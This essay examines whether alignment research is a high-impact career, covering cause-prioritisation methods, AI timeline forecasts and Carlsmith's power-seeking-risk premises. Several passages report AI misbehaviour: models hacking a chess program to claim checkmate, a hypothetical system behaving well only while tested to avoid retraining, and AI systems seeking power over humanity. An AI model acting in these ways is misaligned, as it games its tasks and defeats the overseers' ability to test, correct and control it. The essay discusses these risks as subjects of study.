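# Is alignment research a high-impact career? The premises behind the case and how well each holds

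## What is the argument for a career in alignment research?

Alignment research is technical work meant to make artificial intelligence (AI) systems reliably do what their developers intend, including systems more capable than people. Many members of effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find how to help others most with a given amount of money or time, think it is among the most valuable careers open to them. They think a person can expect to do more good in alignment research than in medicine, for example, or by earning a high salary and giving much of it away.

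The argument combines a method for comparing the world's problems with a set of beliefs about AI. Someone can accept the method and reject the beliefs, so it helps to consider them separately.

### Where one more person does the most good

Effective altruists use the term "cause prioritisation" for comparing problems by how much good extra work on each would do. Cancer causes more ill health than malaria, but a graduate choosing between the two needs to know how much she would add to the work already being done on each. A year of her time might well do more good if she spent it on malaria.

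The usual tool for this comparison has three parts: scale, tractability and neglectedness. (Some writers say "importance" for scale, or "solvability" for tractability.) The grantmaker Coefficient Giving created it, and 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, worked up a quantitative version with staff of the Future of Humanity Institute, a former research group at Oxford. In 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, each part is a ratio:

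- scale = good done / % of the problem solved
- tractability = % of the problem solved / % increase in resources
- neglectedness = % increase in resources / extra person

When the three are multiplied, the middle terms cancel, leaving the good done per extra person, which is the quantity the graduate wanted. Scale is how much better the world would be if the problem were solved. Tractability is the share of the problem that would go away if the effort spent on it doubled. Neglectedness depends on how many people already work on the problem, since one more person increases a workforce of 100 by 1% but a workforce of 100,000 by only 0.001%.

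Suppose that solving a hypothetical problem completely would cut the risk of human extinction by ten percentage points, that 1,000 people already work on it, and that another 1,000 would solve 1% of it. Together, the newcomers would cut the risk by a tenth of a percentage point, an average of one chance in a million each. Earlier newcomers would contribute more than later ones, because people take the best opportunities first. 80,000 Hours thinks that returns usually diminish logarithmically, meaning that each doubling of effort produces the same amount of progress. On that assumption, the first newcomer would contribute about 1.4 times the average and the last about 0.7 times.

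The essay *Effective Altruism* points out that hardly anyone fills in the equation with real numbers. The equation is useful because it splits one unanswerable question into three that people can at least argue about. The answers still depend a good deal on judgement. Tractability is typically the hardest of the three to score, since it means predicting how research will go. A problem may also be neglected because everyone else has correctly seen that it is hopeless. The result also depends on how broadly the problem is defined. "Combating malaria" will always score higher than "global health", because malaria is one of the more promising parts of global health. Similarly, a high score for AI safety work as a whole does not automatically apply to each part of it. Alignment research is one part, alongside policy, evaluation, security and field-building aimed at catastrophic risk from AI.

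Besides the three ratios, the case depends on moral values and personal fit. 80,000 Hours scores scale from the standpoint of longtermism, the view that effects on the distant future are a leading moral priority today, though the equation works with other values too. It also estimates that the top performers in a field often have 10 to 100 times the impact of the median, so personal fit can outweigh a moderate difference between two problems.

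### What alignment researchers are trying to fix

Developers train a modern AI system on an enormous body of data, rewarding some of its outputs and penalising others, rather than writing its behaviour line by line. They then test the system, and sometimes find that it does not behave as they wanted. 80,000 Hours' *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* describes a case in which researchers asked AI models only to win a game of chess, and some of the models hacked the chess program so that it declared an instant checkmate. This satisfied the literal request but defeated its purpose. The hack did no harm in a chess game, but alignment researchers worry about the same gap between instruction and intention in a system that runs a laboratory or a company so capably that nobody can follow every step.

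Greater intelligence would not obviously make an AI system do what people want. Nate Soares argued this in *Four Background Claims* (2015), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the alignment nonprofit he ran. He wrote that a sufficiently intelligent system could work out what people want and still not act on it, because knowing someone's preferences is different from sharing them.

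Soares's essay was an early attempt to explain why alignment research matters, and he mentioned older ones by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser. His four claims were that humans have a general ability to solve problems across very different domains, that AI systems could become much more intelligent than humans, that such systems would shape the future through their decisions, and that they would not be beneficial by default. He answered opposing views on each claim. He called the third claim the most uncertain, since it requires that an AI system could gain a decisive advantage over the rest of the world instead of having to trade with it.

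Even if all four of Soares's claims are true, and AI is therefore enormously important, it doesn't follow that a particular person should work on alignment. The claims don't establish when advanced AI will arrive, and MIRI's researchers tended to have no strong beliefs about this beyond thinking it likely within a century. The four claims also don't establish whether research done today would help the people who eventually build these systems, or whether one more researcher would make a difference to the field.

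### Shlegeris's end-to-end argument

Buck Shlegeris, then a researcher at MIRI, addressed that gap in a talk to the Stanford Effective Altruism club on 19 January 2020. He wanted to give the argument that had persuaded him to do his job, which he distinguished from one that should persuade everyone in the room.

He told the students that as a teenager he had come across a short argument for worrying about AI: very powerful AI would transform the world, nobody knows how to align it, and almost any goal it might have would lead it to kill everyone, so some people should presumably research the problem. He found this convincing for years. By 2020 he considered it a heuristic argument, suggestive but full of holes, and nothing like the reasoning an engineer would trust when designing a car. He proposed instead writing out every step from start to finish, with a question mark beside each one that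 lacks support. If the real reason for believing a step is that other effective altruists seem smart and believe it, that should be written down too.

His example of a hole was that the short argument contains no dates. If AI is 500 years away and people will be running scanned human brains on computers (whole-brain emulation) in 20 years, alignment research is pointless, because the world will have changed beyond recognition long before AI arrives. The same is true if some other catastrophe might end civilisation in 20 years and AI is certainly more than a century away. This is obvious once someone says it, but a person could believe the short argument for years without noticing that it needs dates.

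Shlegeris organised the full story around five "cruxes", claims on which his choice of work depended:

1. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do all the kinds of intellectual work that humans do, would be a big deal if it appeared in a world like the present one.
2. AGI is plausibly less than 50 years away, and it will be the next big deal.
3. People can do good by thinking ahead about AGI.
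4. Developers will put good alignment solutions to use.
5. His own research is the good kind.

Shlegeris counted an event as a "big deal" if it would be foolish to make concrete plans with steps that come after it, much as a five-year plan would be foolish if aliens were going to invade next year. He thought the main weakness in his first crux was that it left out the price. A machine that does an hour of human intellectual work would change nearly everything at $10 but very little at $500,000, because almost nobody's hour is worth that much.

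At the end he put a probability on each crux and multiplied them. He also remarked that the crux about thinking ahead is more naturally given a weight than a probability, to measure how much less useful early work is than work done close to the event.

### Seven premises

The five cruxes were about one man's job in 2020. The list for someone considering the career today is slightly longer, partly because the field has grown and partly because some of the cruxes contain several claims that could each be false on its own. In the first row below, "transformative AI" means AI capable enough to change civilisation, for example by doubling the pace of technological progress.

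| | Premise | Related crux in Shlegeris's talk | Part of the framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Transformative AI may come within a career | AGI would be a big deal; it is plausibly soon | Scale |
| 2 | It may go badly without extra alignment work | Thinking ahead does good | Scale |
| 3 | Researchers can work on the problem in advance | Thinking ahead does good | Tractability |
| 4 | Work now is worth enough compared with work later | Thinking ahead does good | None |
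| 5 | Developers will use the results | Developers will use good solutions | Tractability |
| 6 | One more researcher adds something | His own research is the good kind | Neglectedness and tractability |
| 7 | The outcome matters enough compared with other causes | AGI would be a big deal, and the next one | Scale |

The argument depends most on Shlegeris's crux about thinking ahead, which is open to three different doubts. First, researchers might be able to study a problem in advance but not need to, because companies that want to sell a working product will solve it anyway. Second, the problem might be real, but nobody may be able to make progress on it until the dangerous systems exist. Third, early work might be useful, but so much less useful than work done once those systems exist that a young researcher would do better to spend the intervening years on something else. Evidence against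 one of these doubts may not address the other two.

Shlegeris's crux about his own research was whether MIRI's line of work was a good one. A newcomer has to ask the same about whichever line of work she joins, and also whether someone else would have done that work a few months later without her. Calling AGI the next big deal compares it with other possible upheavals (he thought biosecurity risks were the most likely to prove this wrong). It doesn't establish how alignment research compares with other causes, such as buying malaria nets.

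The scale, tractability and neglectedness framework does not account for the timing premise, because a person-year of work has the same value in its equation whenever it is done. 80,000 Hours admits that it has no general way of dealing with problems that will attract far more effort in future than they do today. Alignment may well be such a problem, since interest in it tends to rise as AI systems become more capable.

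The premises also fail in different ways. If transformative AI is centuries off, the case for the career mostly collapses. If early work is worth a tenth as much as late work, the case shrinks by a factor of ten, and whether the career is still worthwhile depends on how strong the case was to begin with. A career may also do good by a route other than the one planned, so a premise can fail without removing all of the career's value. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety technical research*, a guide to the career, advises that people who find the technical problem intractable may be able to move into AI governance, where technical training is scarce.

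### The case as 80,000 Hours makes it now

80,000 Hours has ranked risks from AI as the world's most pressing problem since 2016, and has recently reorganised around that judgement. In *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025), it gave three reasons for the change: AI companies might plausibly develop AGI within a decade, the risks are significant, and people have done fairly little to reduce them. In its current strategy, 80,000 Hours (2026) calls catastrophic-scale problems from advanced AI the most pressing in the world "by a considerable margin".

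That endorses AI safety work in general more strongly than alignment research in particular. The strategy names power-seeking AI systems, extreme concentration of power and AI-enabled biological risks as examples. Only the first is mainly an alignment problem. A system that did exactly what its developers intended could still help them seize power.

The charity's profile of power-seeking AI gives the fullest statement of the case for working on alignment specifically. It breaks the case into five claims: people will probably build advanced AI systems with long-term goals; such systems may be inclined to seek power over humanity; they could succeed; people might build them without enough safeguards, despite the risks; and work on the problem is both tractable and neglected. The first four claims support the conclusion that AI may go badly. Only the fifth addresses what a would-be researcher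 needs to know about her own contribution.

The claim about missing safeguards also both supports and weakens the case for alignment research. 80,000 Hours argues that competition between companies and between countries could push developers to release systems they have not made safe, which would increase the need for alignment work. But the same pressure could lead developers to ignore an alignment technique that slows them down or makes their systems perform worse, in which case the research would not help. 80,000 Hours accepts a version of this objection in its career guide, where it says a solution is useful in practice only if the AI systems that use it can compete economically with less safe ones.

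The guide concludes that technical safety research "may just be the highest-impact thing" a person can do with a career, provided that it suits them. That condition matters because 80,000 Hours' *Top career paths*, which offers more than 20 guides to different careers, advises readers to list a broad range of high-impact options and then choose among them by fit. 80,000 Hours also thinks the problem is only "moderately tractable", says that it is highly uncertain, and warns that whatever a researcher works on, some colleagues will probably consider it useless.

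Some people may think alignment research does more harm than good. 80,000 Hours ranks the risk of doing harm as the most important drawback, because people in the field disagree about which approaches work and sometimes about whether a given approach increases the danger. The argument for the career therefore requires that an additional researcher do enough good to outweigh any harm she does by bringing dangerous systems closer.

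## Is transformative AI close enough to plan a career around?

The premise contains three claims: that AI able to do people's intellectual work would change the world, that it may arrive within a working life, and that it may arrive before a more important upheaval, such as an engineered pandemic or a war between great powers. Each could be false even if the other two are true. Most public argument about timelines concerns only the date, which would not settle the question by itself.

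### What an hour of AI work would cost

Shlegeris argued that the effect of a machine able to do people's intellectual work would depend on its price. At $500,000 an hour, it would change very little. That was his estimate of the most anyone earns, or a billion dollars for a year of 2,000 working hours. At $100 an hour, the machine would compete with well-trained professionals in rich countries, and at $10 it would change nearly everything.

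The date to plan around is therefore when such AI becomes cheap, which could be well after someone first builds it. As an exercise, Shlegeris suggested starting at $10,000 an hour and halving the price every 18 months, which would bring it to $100 after about ten years and $10 after about fifteen. But he expected the price to fall faster, from far too high to very low within a few years. He had seen an estimate, which he called very uncertain, that renting enough computing power to match a human brain would cost about $6 an hour. He also guessed that training such a system would cost much more than running it, so a system too expensive to run would probably be too expensive to create.

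His audience pointed out that a costly machine might still sell. A machine that thinks many times faster than a person is worth more per hour, and governments sometimes spend heavily on a technology because they fear falling behind a rival. Shlegeris accepted both points, which mean that AI could start to matter somewhat before it is cheap.

Inexperience could also delay the change. In a July 2026 interview with Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord compared a superintelligent system fresh from a data centre to the most gifted graduate of the year. A newspaper would hire that graduate as a junior reporter, but it wouldn't make her the editor. Some experience takes calendar time, since nobody can learn from a business cycle that hasn't happened yet. Ord put the gap between extreme intelligence and senior-level competence at six months to 20 years, depending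 on the job. That gap would slow the effect on the economy, but a system might well become dangerous before it could do senior-level work.

### A forecast from sixty years of failure

To estimate when AGI will arrive, Shlegeris began with Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for the chance of something that has not happened yet. Applied to AGI, the rule assumes that every year of trying has the same unknown chance of success, and that every value of that chance between 0 and 1 is equally likely at the outset. Each failed year makes the high values less credible. After n failures in a row, the chance of success in the next year is 1/(n + 2). Shlegeris counted about 60 years of attempts up to 2020, which gives a chance of 1 in 62.

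The chance of failing for another 50 years is the product of 50 such terms:

(61/62) × (62/63) × … × (110/111) = 61/111

Nearly all the terms cancel, so the chance of at least one success within 50 years is 1 − 61/111, or 45%. (Shlegeris said around 40%.) The wait for even odds is always about as long as the wait so far, in this case 61 years.

Counting in months instead of years hardly changes the result, though one listener objected that a year is an arbitrary unit. A single month has a much smaller chance of success, but there are 600 months in 50 years, and the answer is still 45%. Another listener asked about summoning demons. If people have been trying for 5,000 years, the same formula gives them a 1% chance of succeeding in the next 50, because it assumes from the start that success is possible.

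The formula also leaves out progress in AI. After another six years without AGI, the 50-year chance falls from 45% to 43%. Someone who relied on the formula alone would have grown slightly more sceptical between 2020 and 2026, while AI systems went from writing passable paragraphs to writing much of the software at the companies that build them. Shlegeris claimed only that such rules limit how foolish a forecaster can be. An audience member disputed even that, because a different starting assumption can produce any answer.

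Counting researcher-years instead of calendar years gives a far shorter wait. The chance of AGI then reaches 50% once the field has done as much research again as in its whole history. Because AI has grown so quickly, most of that research is recent. In a field that grows by 10% a year, the running total doubles about every seven years. Shlegeris thought that the number of able 18-year-olds choosing AI had risen perhaps tenfold in a decade, and at that rate the total would double in about three years. He put the wait at ten years or less. This estimate assumes that a year of research today is as likely to produce AGI as a year of research in 1970, which is doubtful if people make the easy discoveries first. Weighing all this, he put the chance of AGI within 50 years at roughly 70%.

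### Where forecasts stood in late 2026

Forecasters now have much more evidence, but they forecast different things. Ord's threshold for transformative AI is a system that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. He chose this threshold because he wants to know the deadline for solving alignment. His median is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years.

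Ord thinks everyone should have a distribution about that wide. Well-informed people disagree, and most of them are individually unsure. His best example is Daniel Kokotajlo, who helped write the scenario *AI 2027* and is one of the best-known believers in short timelines. Earlier in 2026, Kokotajlo's forecast for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks peaked in 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance that it would arrive by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord calculated that this forecast implied a 28% chance of arrival during the current American presidential term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after that, and 24% later.

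Kokotajlo's group has since moved towards earlier dates. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought his median for an "automated coder" forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. An AI company has an automated coder when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In August the AI Futures Project judged that events were moving 70–90% as fast as in *AI 2027*. In the *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027. Roughly, a company has one when it would do better with AI researchers alone than with the world's best human team and no AI. Their forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development much.

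In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz put the chance of such a system in 2027 at a little under 50%. He reported that Eli Lifland's median forecast had moved from about 2030 to 2027, and worried that some people were treating superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline rather than a possibility.

Other groups expect a longer wait. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts, along with superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The institute set a demanding threshold, since a single occupation that AI is slow to master is enough to delay meeting it. The institute also thinks its median expert has been substantially underestimating progress. Forecasters on the site Metaculus now expect "weakly general AI", the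 easier of two milestones, later than they once did.

| Forecaster | Threshold | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 |
| Kokotajlo, earlier in 2026 | As good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Median 2030 |
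| Metaculus, July 2026 | "First general AI system" | October 2032 |
| Ord, July 2026 | Could take over if misaligned; doubles the pace of progress | Median 2038 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026 | Better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | If before 2100, median 2047 (superforecasters) or 2050 (experts) |

Some of this disagreement exists only because the forecasts are for different milestones. A company could have a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 and still need years to produce something that beats good lawyers, managers and teachers at their jobs. But Kokotajlo and the institute's experts set fairly similar thresholds, and their medians were already about 20 years apart before November.

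### How long a task can AI complete?

The evidence that forecasters cite most often comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR times human experts on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to AI models. A model's "time horizon" is how long the experts take on tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explained in 2025 that METR had to combine three collections of tasks because no single test was both easy enough for the oldest models and hard enough for the newest. Some of the tasks take a person seconds and others take many hours.

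The newsletter Understanding AI gives the figures for successive models. GPT-3.5, which powered the original ChatGPT, could do tasks that take a programmer about 30 seconds. That task length rose to 4 minutes with GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes with o1 in December 2024, three hours with GPT-5 in August 2025, and 12 hours with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. METR first estimated that this horizon doubled every seven months, but in January 2026 it put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days.

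Models' time horizons are now becoming hard to measure, and in May 2026 METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The AI Futures Project also admits it doesn't know how long a horizon AI would need to replace a programmer, or even whether any finite horizon would be enough. For that reason it now prefers to extrapolate how much AI speeds programmers up.

The tasks must also be ones that a computer can mark, which leaves out much of what makes real work difficult. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam compared the extrapolations with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. He found that the tasks AI could complete there were much shorter than the trend implied. Between June and October 2026, the length of task that AI could complete inside OpenAI with an 80% success rate also grew far more slowly than the forecasts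 required. Naam accepts that the systems are impressive, but argues that forecasters built their models before any real-world data existed and should now revise them.

### Has AI research begun to speed itself up?

If AI systems are speeding up AI research, extrapolating any of these trends may give too late a date. In the spring of 2026 the evidence for this was thin. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) reported strong signs of acceleration on three of four measures, but attributed the acceleration to reasoning models, a new kind of system. Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, thought it was too early to tell. The most striking new model was a single data point, and its developer, Anthropic, might simply have used an unusual amount of computing power to train it.

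METR then spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 of its employees. It published the results on 5 November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. It tentatively guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

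Researchers would have to work much more than twice as fast to double the pace of AI progress, as Ajeya Cotra (2026) explained in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. (She works at METR but took no part in the assessment.) AI improves through both greater computing power and better algorithms. If each had contributed half of past progress, and computing power kept growing at its old rate, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast for total progress to double. Cotra allows a range of two to three times. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, progress on algorithms rises only with the square root of labour, so researchers must work four to nine times as fast. Faster progress also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, which brings her rough estimate to ten times.

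If that is right, and faster researchers build better AI that speeds them up further, change could come very quickly. Cotra's naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. The assessment was also the biggest single reason for the AI Futures Project's new forecast. In the project's most aggressive model, run less than three months earlier, the chance of so large a speed-up from AI by November was under 4%. Lifland and colleagues then tried several methods, and their central estimates for when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive fell between February 2027 and mid-2028. That agreement is weaker support than it looks, because most of the methods rely on figures from Anthropic and would all be wrong if those figures were misleading.

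The estimate of the speed-up falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes models from other companies (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). The index behind the estimate measures tasks that are easy to check, and progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. Anthropic's staff said in informal polls that AI makes them about 12 times as productive, which is close to Cotra's ten, but METR considered the polls very weak evidence. Outsiders can't examine most of the best evidence, because Anthropic removed it from the published version. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, defended the redactions in a statement, saying that the details might help others go faster (reproduced in ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

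Ord also has a reason to doubt that AI progress will explode that doesn't depend on the data. Until the twentieth century, he told Wiblin, mathematicians spent about half their time on numerical calculation. Calculators then took over all of it, but progress in mathematics did not explode. A tool that does half of a job instantly can at most double a worker's output, because the other half takes as long as before. The effect on AI research therefore depends on what work remains once AI systems do the programming and run the experiments. If progress comes mainly from trying small changes and keeping the ones that help, AI might do all of it, and growth could be explosive. But progress may instead depend on rare creative ideas, which current systems have yet to show they can supply. Ord thought an explosion unlikely but credible, and said he couldn't rule out transformative AI within nine months.

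He said this four months before METR's assessment. That assessment should raise anyone's estimate of the chance that transformative AI arrives before 2030, but it does less to answer his question about creative ideas. METR concluded that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training a model on its own. It saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in that finding because it had changed its mind about bottlenecks several times during the assessment.

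### Could another upheaval come first?

Shlegeris also had to consider whether something else would transform the world before AI did. He thought biosecurity risks were the most likely to do so, followed by a group that included nuclear or great-power war, a stable dystopia and whole-brain emulation. He ranked climate change below these, and supervolcanoes and asteroids last, since natural events that could kill everyone are very rare in the Earth's history.

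He put AI ahead of engineered pandemics because many clever people earn their living making AI systems more capable, while very few want to kill everyone with a pathogen. That is a fair point about deliberate attacks, but it does less to rule out an accident.

His answer on nuclear war was weaker. He appealed to Laplace's rule and noted that nuclear weapons had existed for 80 years. But under that rule, 80 years without a nuclear war implies a 38% chance of one in the next 50, not far below the 45% it gives for AGI. His argument is stronger if AI is closer, because the rule gives a 13% chance of nuclear war over the 12 years to Ord's median date. Evidence for shorter timelines therefore also makes AI more likely to be the next upheaval.

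Events since Shlegeris gave his talk in January 2020 have been a small test of this. AI development sped up despite a pandemic and a major war in Europe. An upheaval would have to be much worse than either to make planning for AI pointless.

### How near is near enough?

Shlegeris doubted that he could do research that would improve a single event more than 50 years away, and said he would rethink his life plans if he learned that AGI was certain to take longer than that. The forecasts in the table easily meet this standard. Even those from the Forecasting Research Institute's experts, the most cautious group, imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. They give an 80% chance that it comes before 2100 and, if it does, even odds that it comes by 2050. To reject the premise, someone would need to be confident that nearly all of these forecasters are wrong in the same direction.

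As of late 2026, the greater problem for a newcomer is that transformative AI may arrive too soon for her to contribute. If she needs three years of training, Ord's distribution gives about a 10% chance that it arrives before she is ready, which weakens the case for the career only slightly. Lifland and colleagues forecast that AI systems will probably be better than the best human researchers by then, unless companies or governments slow development down.

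## Would AI go badly without extra alignment research?

Companies already have a commercial reason to build AI systems that do what customers want. The case for a career in alignment research therefore depends on AI remaining seriously dangerous despite the work companies will do anyway to sell their products and avoid lawsuits.

Shlegeris gave his Stanford audience a strong reason to doubt that AI would go badly without extra alignment research. He summed it up as "problems solve themselves". For example, most possible designs for a spaceship to Mars don't carry enough food for the trip, but nobody needs to start working on that problem, because the people who build and board spaceships don't want to starve. Nor does anyone need to campaign against cars with a gun in the steering wheel that shoots the driver, since nobody would buy one. Shlegeris thought this was a really good default argument.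 He said that anyone who considers alignment research important has to explain how AI differs from the spaceship and the car.

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) is the fullest attempt to do so. Joe Carlsmith, who then worked at Open Philanthropy (the grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving), began by granting much of the objection. He wrote that if engineers can't stop a house-cleaning robot from killing the cat, the likely result is that few people buy the robot, so few cats die. Failures that do reach the public are expensive. The crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX cost the company an estimated $20 billion directly, and tens of billions more in cancelled orders.

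In all these examples, people can see the failure, whoever caused it suffers for it, and the next design can fix it. Carlsmith worries that none of this may be true of advanced AI.

### How AI differs from a spaceship

An AI system, unlike a bridge, might behave differently when it is being inspected. Suppose it has goals that its developer didn't intend, and it can predict that misbehaving in a test would lead the developer to retrain it. It would then serve those goals best by behaving well until the test is over. So the better a system is at predicting what testers look for, the weaker a good test result is as evidence that the system is safe.

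Carlsmith cites a rudimentary case from computer science. Charles Ofria was studying simulated organisms, which are programs that copy themselves and mutate, and wanted to limit how fast they replicated. He had his software measure each mutant in an isolated test environment and delete any that replicated faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognise the test environment and stop replicating there. Ofria then randomised the test to make it harder to recognise, and they evolved to replicate quickly only some of the time, so some still got through. Deleting the programs that failed was enough to produce this behaviour, even though they were far too simple to understand what a test was.

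Developers train AI systems instead of designing them part by part, so they understand these systems less well than engineers understand bridges. Researchers are trying to work out what happens inside the systems, but companies can train and sell larger ones without waiting for the results.

Mistakes with AI may also be harder to undo, and trial and error works poorly when the first serious mistake might be irreversible. Aeroplanes became safe after many crashes, each of which did limited harm. Carlsmith thinks a misaligned system that can copy itself is more like an engineered virus, which becomes harder to contain as it spreads.

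The incentives could be worse too. A developer keeps the profit from a risky system while everyone shares the danger, much as with carbon emissions. If a rival is close behind, a company could lose its lead by spending time on safety, so even a cautious company may take more risk than it would like. But competition doesn't make careless deployment inevitable. Carlsmith points out that drug companies also race to be first, and regulation and legal liability seem to stop them from abandoning safety. AI companies also have a better reason to be careful than coal companies do, because their executives would die too if their system killed everyone.

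### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith focused on AI systems that seek power, because power helps with almost any long-term goal. A system wouldn't need to hate people to come into conflict with them. It would only need a goal that people might interfere with. He split the path to catastrophe by 2070 into six premises and gave each a probability, assuming that the ones before it were true:

1. People will be able to build, at a feasible cost, AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power (such as scientific research, hacking or military strategy), that make and carry out plans, and that understand what gaining power over people would achieve. He gave this 65%.
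2. There will be strong incentives to build such systems: 80%. His main doubt was that collections of specialised tools might do the same work.
3. It will be much harder to build systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than to build systems that do but still look attractive to deploy: 40%.
4. Some deployed systems will seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion of damage in total: 65%.
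5. This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power: 40%.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe, meaning that it drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity: 95%.

The third premise contains most of the technical problem, and Carlsmith found it the hardest to judge. He expected it to be very difficult to build a system that would never seek power. But a system only has to behave well in the situations it will meet, and developers can limit its abilities and opportunities. Similarly, an employer can safely hire a contractor who cares only about his own income, because she pays him for the work and doesn't give him access to the company's bank account. This arrangement fails if the contractor can hack into the account.

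The fourth premise depends on whether anyone would have a reason to deploy a system that might seize power. Carlsmith compares such systems to imaginary chimpanzees that are brilliant scientists and strategists. They cooperate when given the right incentives but would seize power if they had the chance. In a pandemic, people would want to use the chimpanzees if they knew they could quickly design a vaccine. A politician who needed to win an election would also want to use them, and anyone who refused might lose to someone who used them.

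The six probabilities multiply to about 5%. Carlsmith treated this number as uncertain, since low and high estimates for the premises gave results ranging from about 1% to about 40%. By May 2022 he had raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

Some readers thought that even this approach understated the danger. One commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* objected that a 5% chance of catastrophe means being 95% confident of avoiding one, which seemed like a lot. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* added that the way the risk is divided into premises may bias readers towards low estimates.

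Carlsmith's first premise looks more probable now than it did in 2021. If it were certain, his original figures would give an overall probability of 8% instead of 5%. His estimate for the third premise should probably rise too, because he allowed up to 50 years for progress on alignment, and most of the forecasts in the previous section leave much less time.

These probabilities are forecasts of what will happen, so they already account for the alignment research Carlsmith expected people to do. They are therefore a better guide to the need for extra work than an estimate of how dangerous AI would be if everyone ignored the problem. But they don't show how much of the remaining risk another researcher could remove.

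### What superforecasters made of the premises

Good Judgment, a forecasting company, later asked superforecasters to review Carlsmith's report and estimate the same six probabilities. They first worked alone, then discussed the questions online, where they could challenge each other, and had a final chance to change their answers in May 2023. Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith's employer, paid for most of the project after its first funder collapsed. Carlsmith reported the results in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, and the table compares the group's medians with his original estimates.

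| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People can build powerful planning systems | 65% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
| 3. Aligned ones are much harder to build | 40% | 58% |
| 4. More than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| 5. Permanent loss of human power | 40% | 5% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
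| All six | 5% | 1% |

The superforecasters gave higher probabilities than Carlsmith to the first three premises, including the difficulty of alignment. Multiplying the probabilities of the first four premises gives fairly similar estimates of the chance that power-seeking AI does more than $1 trillion of damage by 2070, about 14% from Carlsmith's figures and about 10% from the superforecasters'.

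Carlsmith and the superforecasters disagree much more about what happens after that. Carlsmith put $1 trillion at roughly the damage from six Hurricane Katrinas, far short of humanity losing control for good. He still gave a 40% chance that the problem would grow into a permanent loss of control, whereas the superforecasters gave 5%. So the superforecasters expected alignment to be hard and thought large accidents were a real possibility, but they trusted people to regain control.

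The sixth and last premise is partly a question of ethics. Someone might think that AI systems would create a good future even after taking power from people, and skill at forecasting doesn't settle whether that is right. Without this premise, Carlsmith's figures give a 5% chance that humanity loses power, and the superforecasters' figures give 0.5%.

Their median estimates for the six premises multiply to about 0.2%, well below the 1% they gave when considering all six together. They also gave a 6% chance of existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200, if AGI arrives by 2070. That question has a later deadline and covers more kinds of disaster, but the 6% answer shows that 1% was not their estimate of the whole danger.

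Carlsmith lowered his estimate only a little. He didn't find the superforecasters' written arguments persuasive, and he was unsure how far to trust their record on questions that take decades to resolve. He already knew that many thoughtful people were less worried than he was. But he accepted that he had to adjust his estimate somewhat, since he would have become more confident if the superforecasters had agreed with him.

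Either set of forecasts could easily be off by more than a factor of two. Carlsmith's friends and colleagues were mostly people who already worried about AI, and he thought this had probably biased him. The superforecasters gave their final answers two months after the release of GPT-4, when AI systems were far less capable than they are now. Even so, the gap between 1% and more than 10% matters for choosing a career, because it changes the scale of the problem by a factor of ten, regardless of how much a researcher can do about it.

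### Would capable AI systems seek power?

Other sceptics doubt that AI systems will develop dangerous goals. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) listed gaps in an argument that she summarised in three steps: superhuman AI systems will probably pursue goals, most of those goals will be very bad for people, and systems with bad goals will take control of the future.

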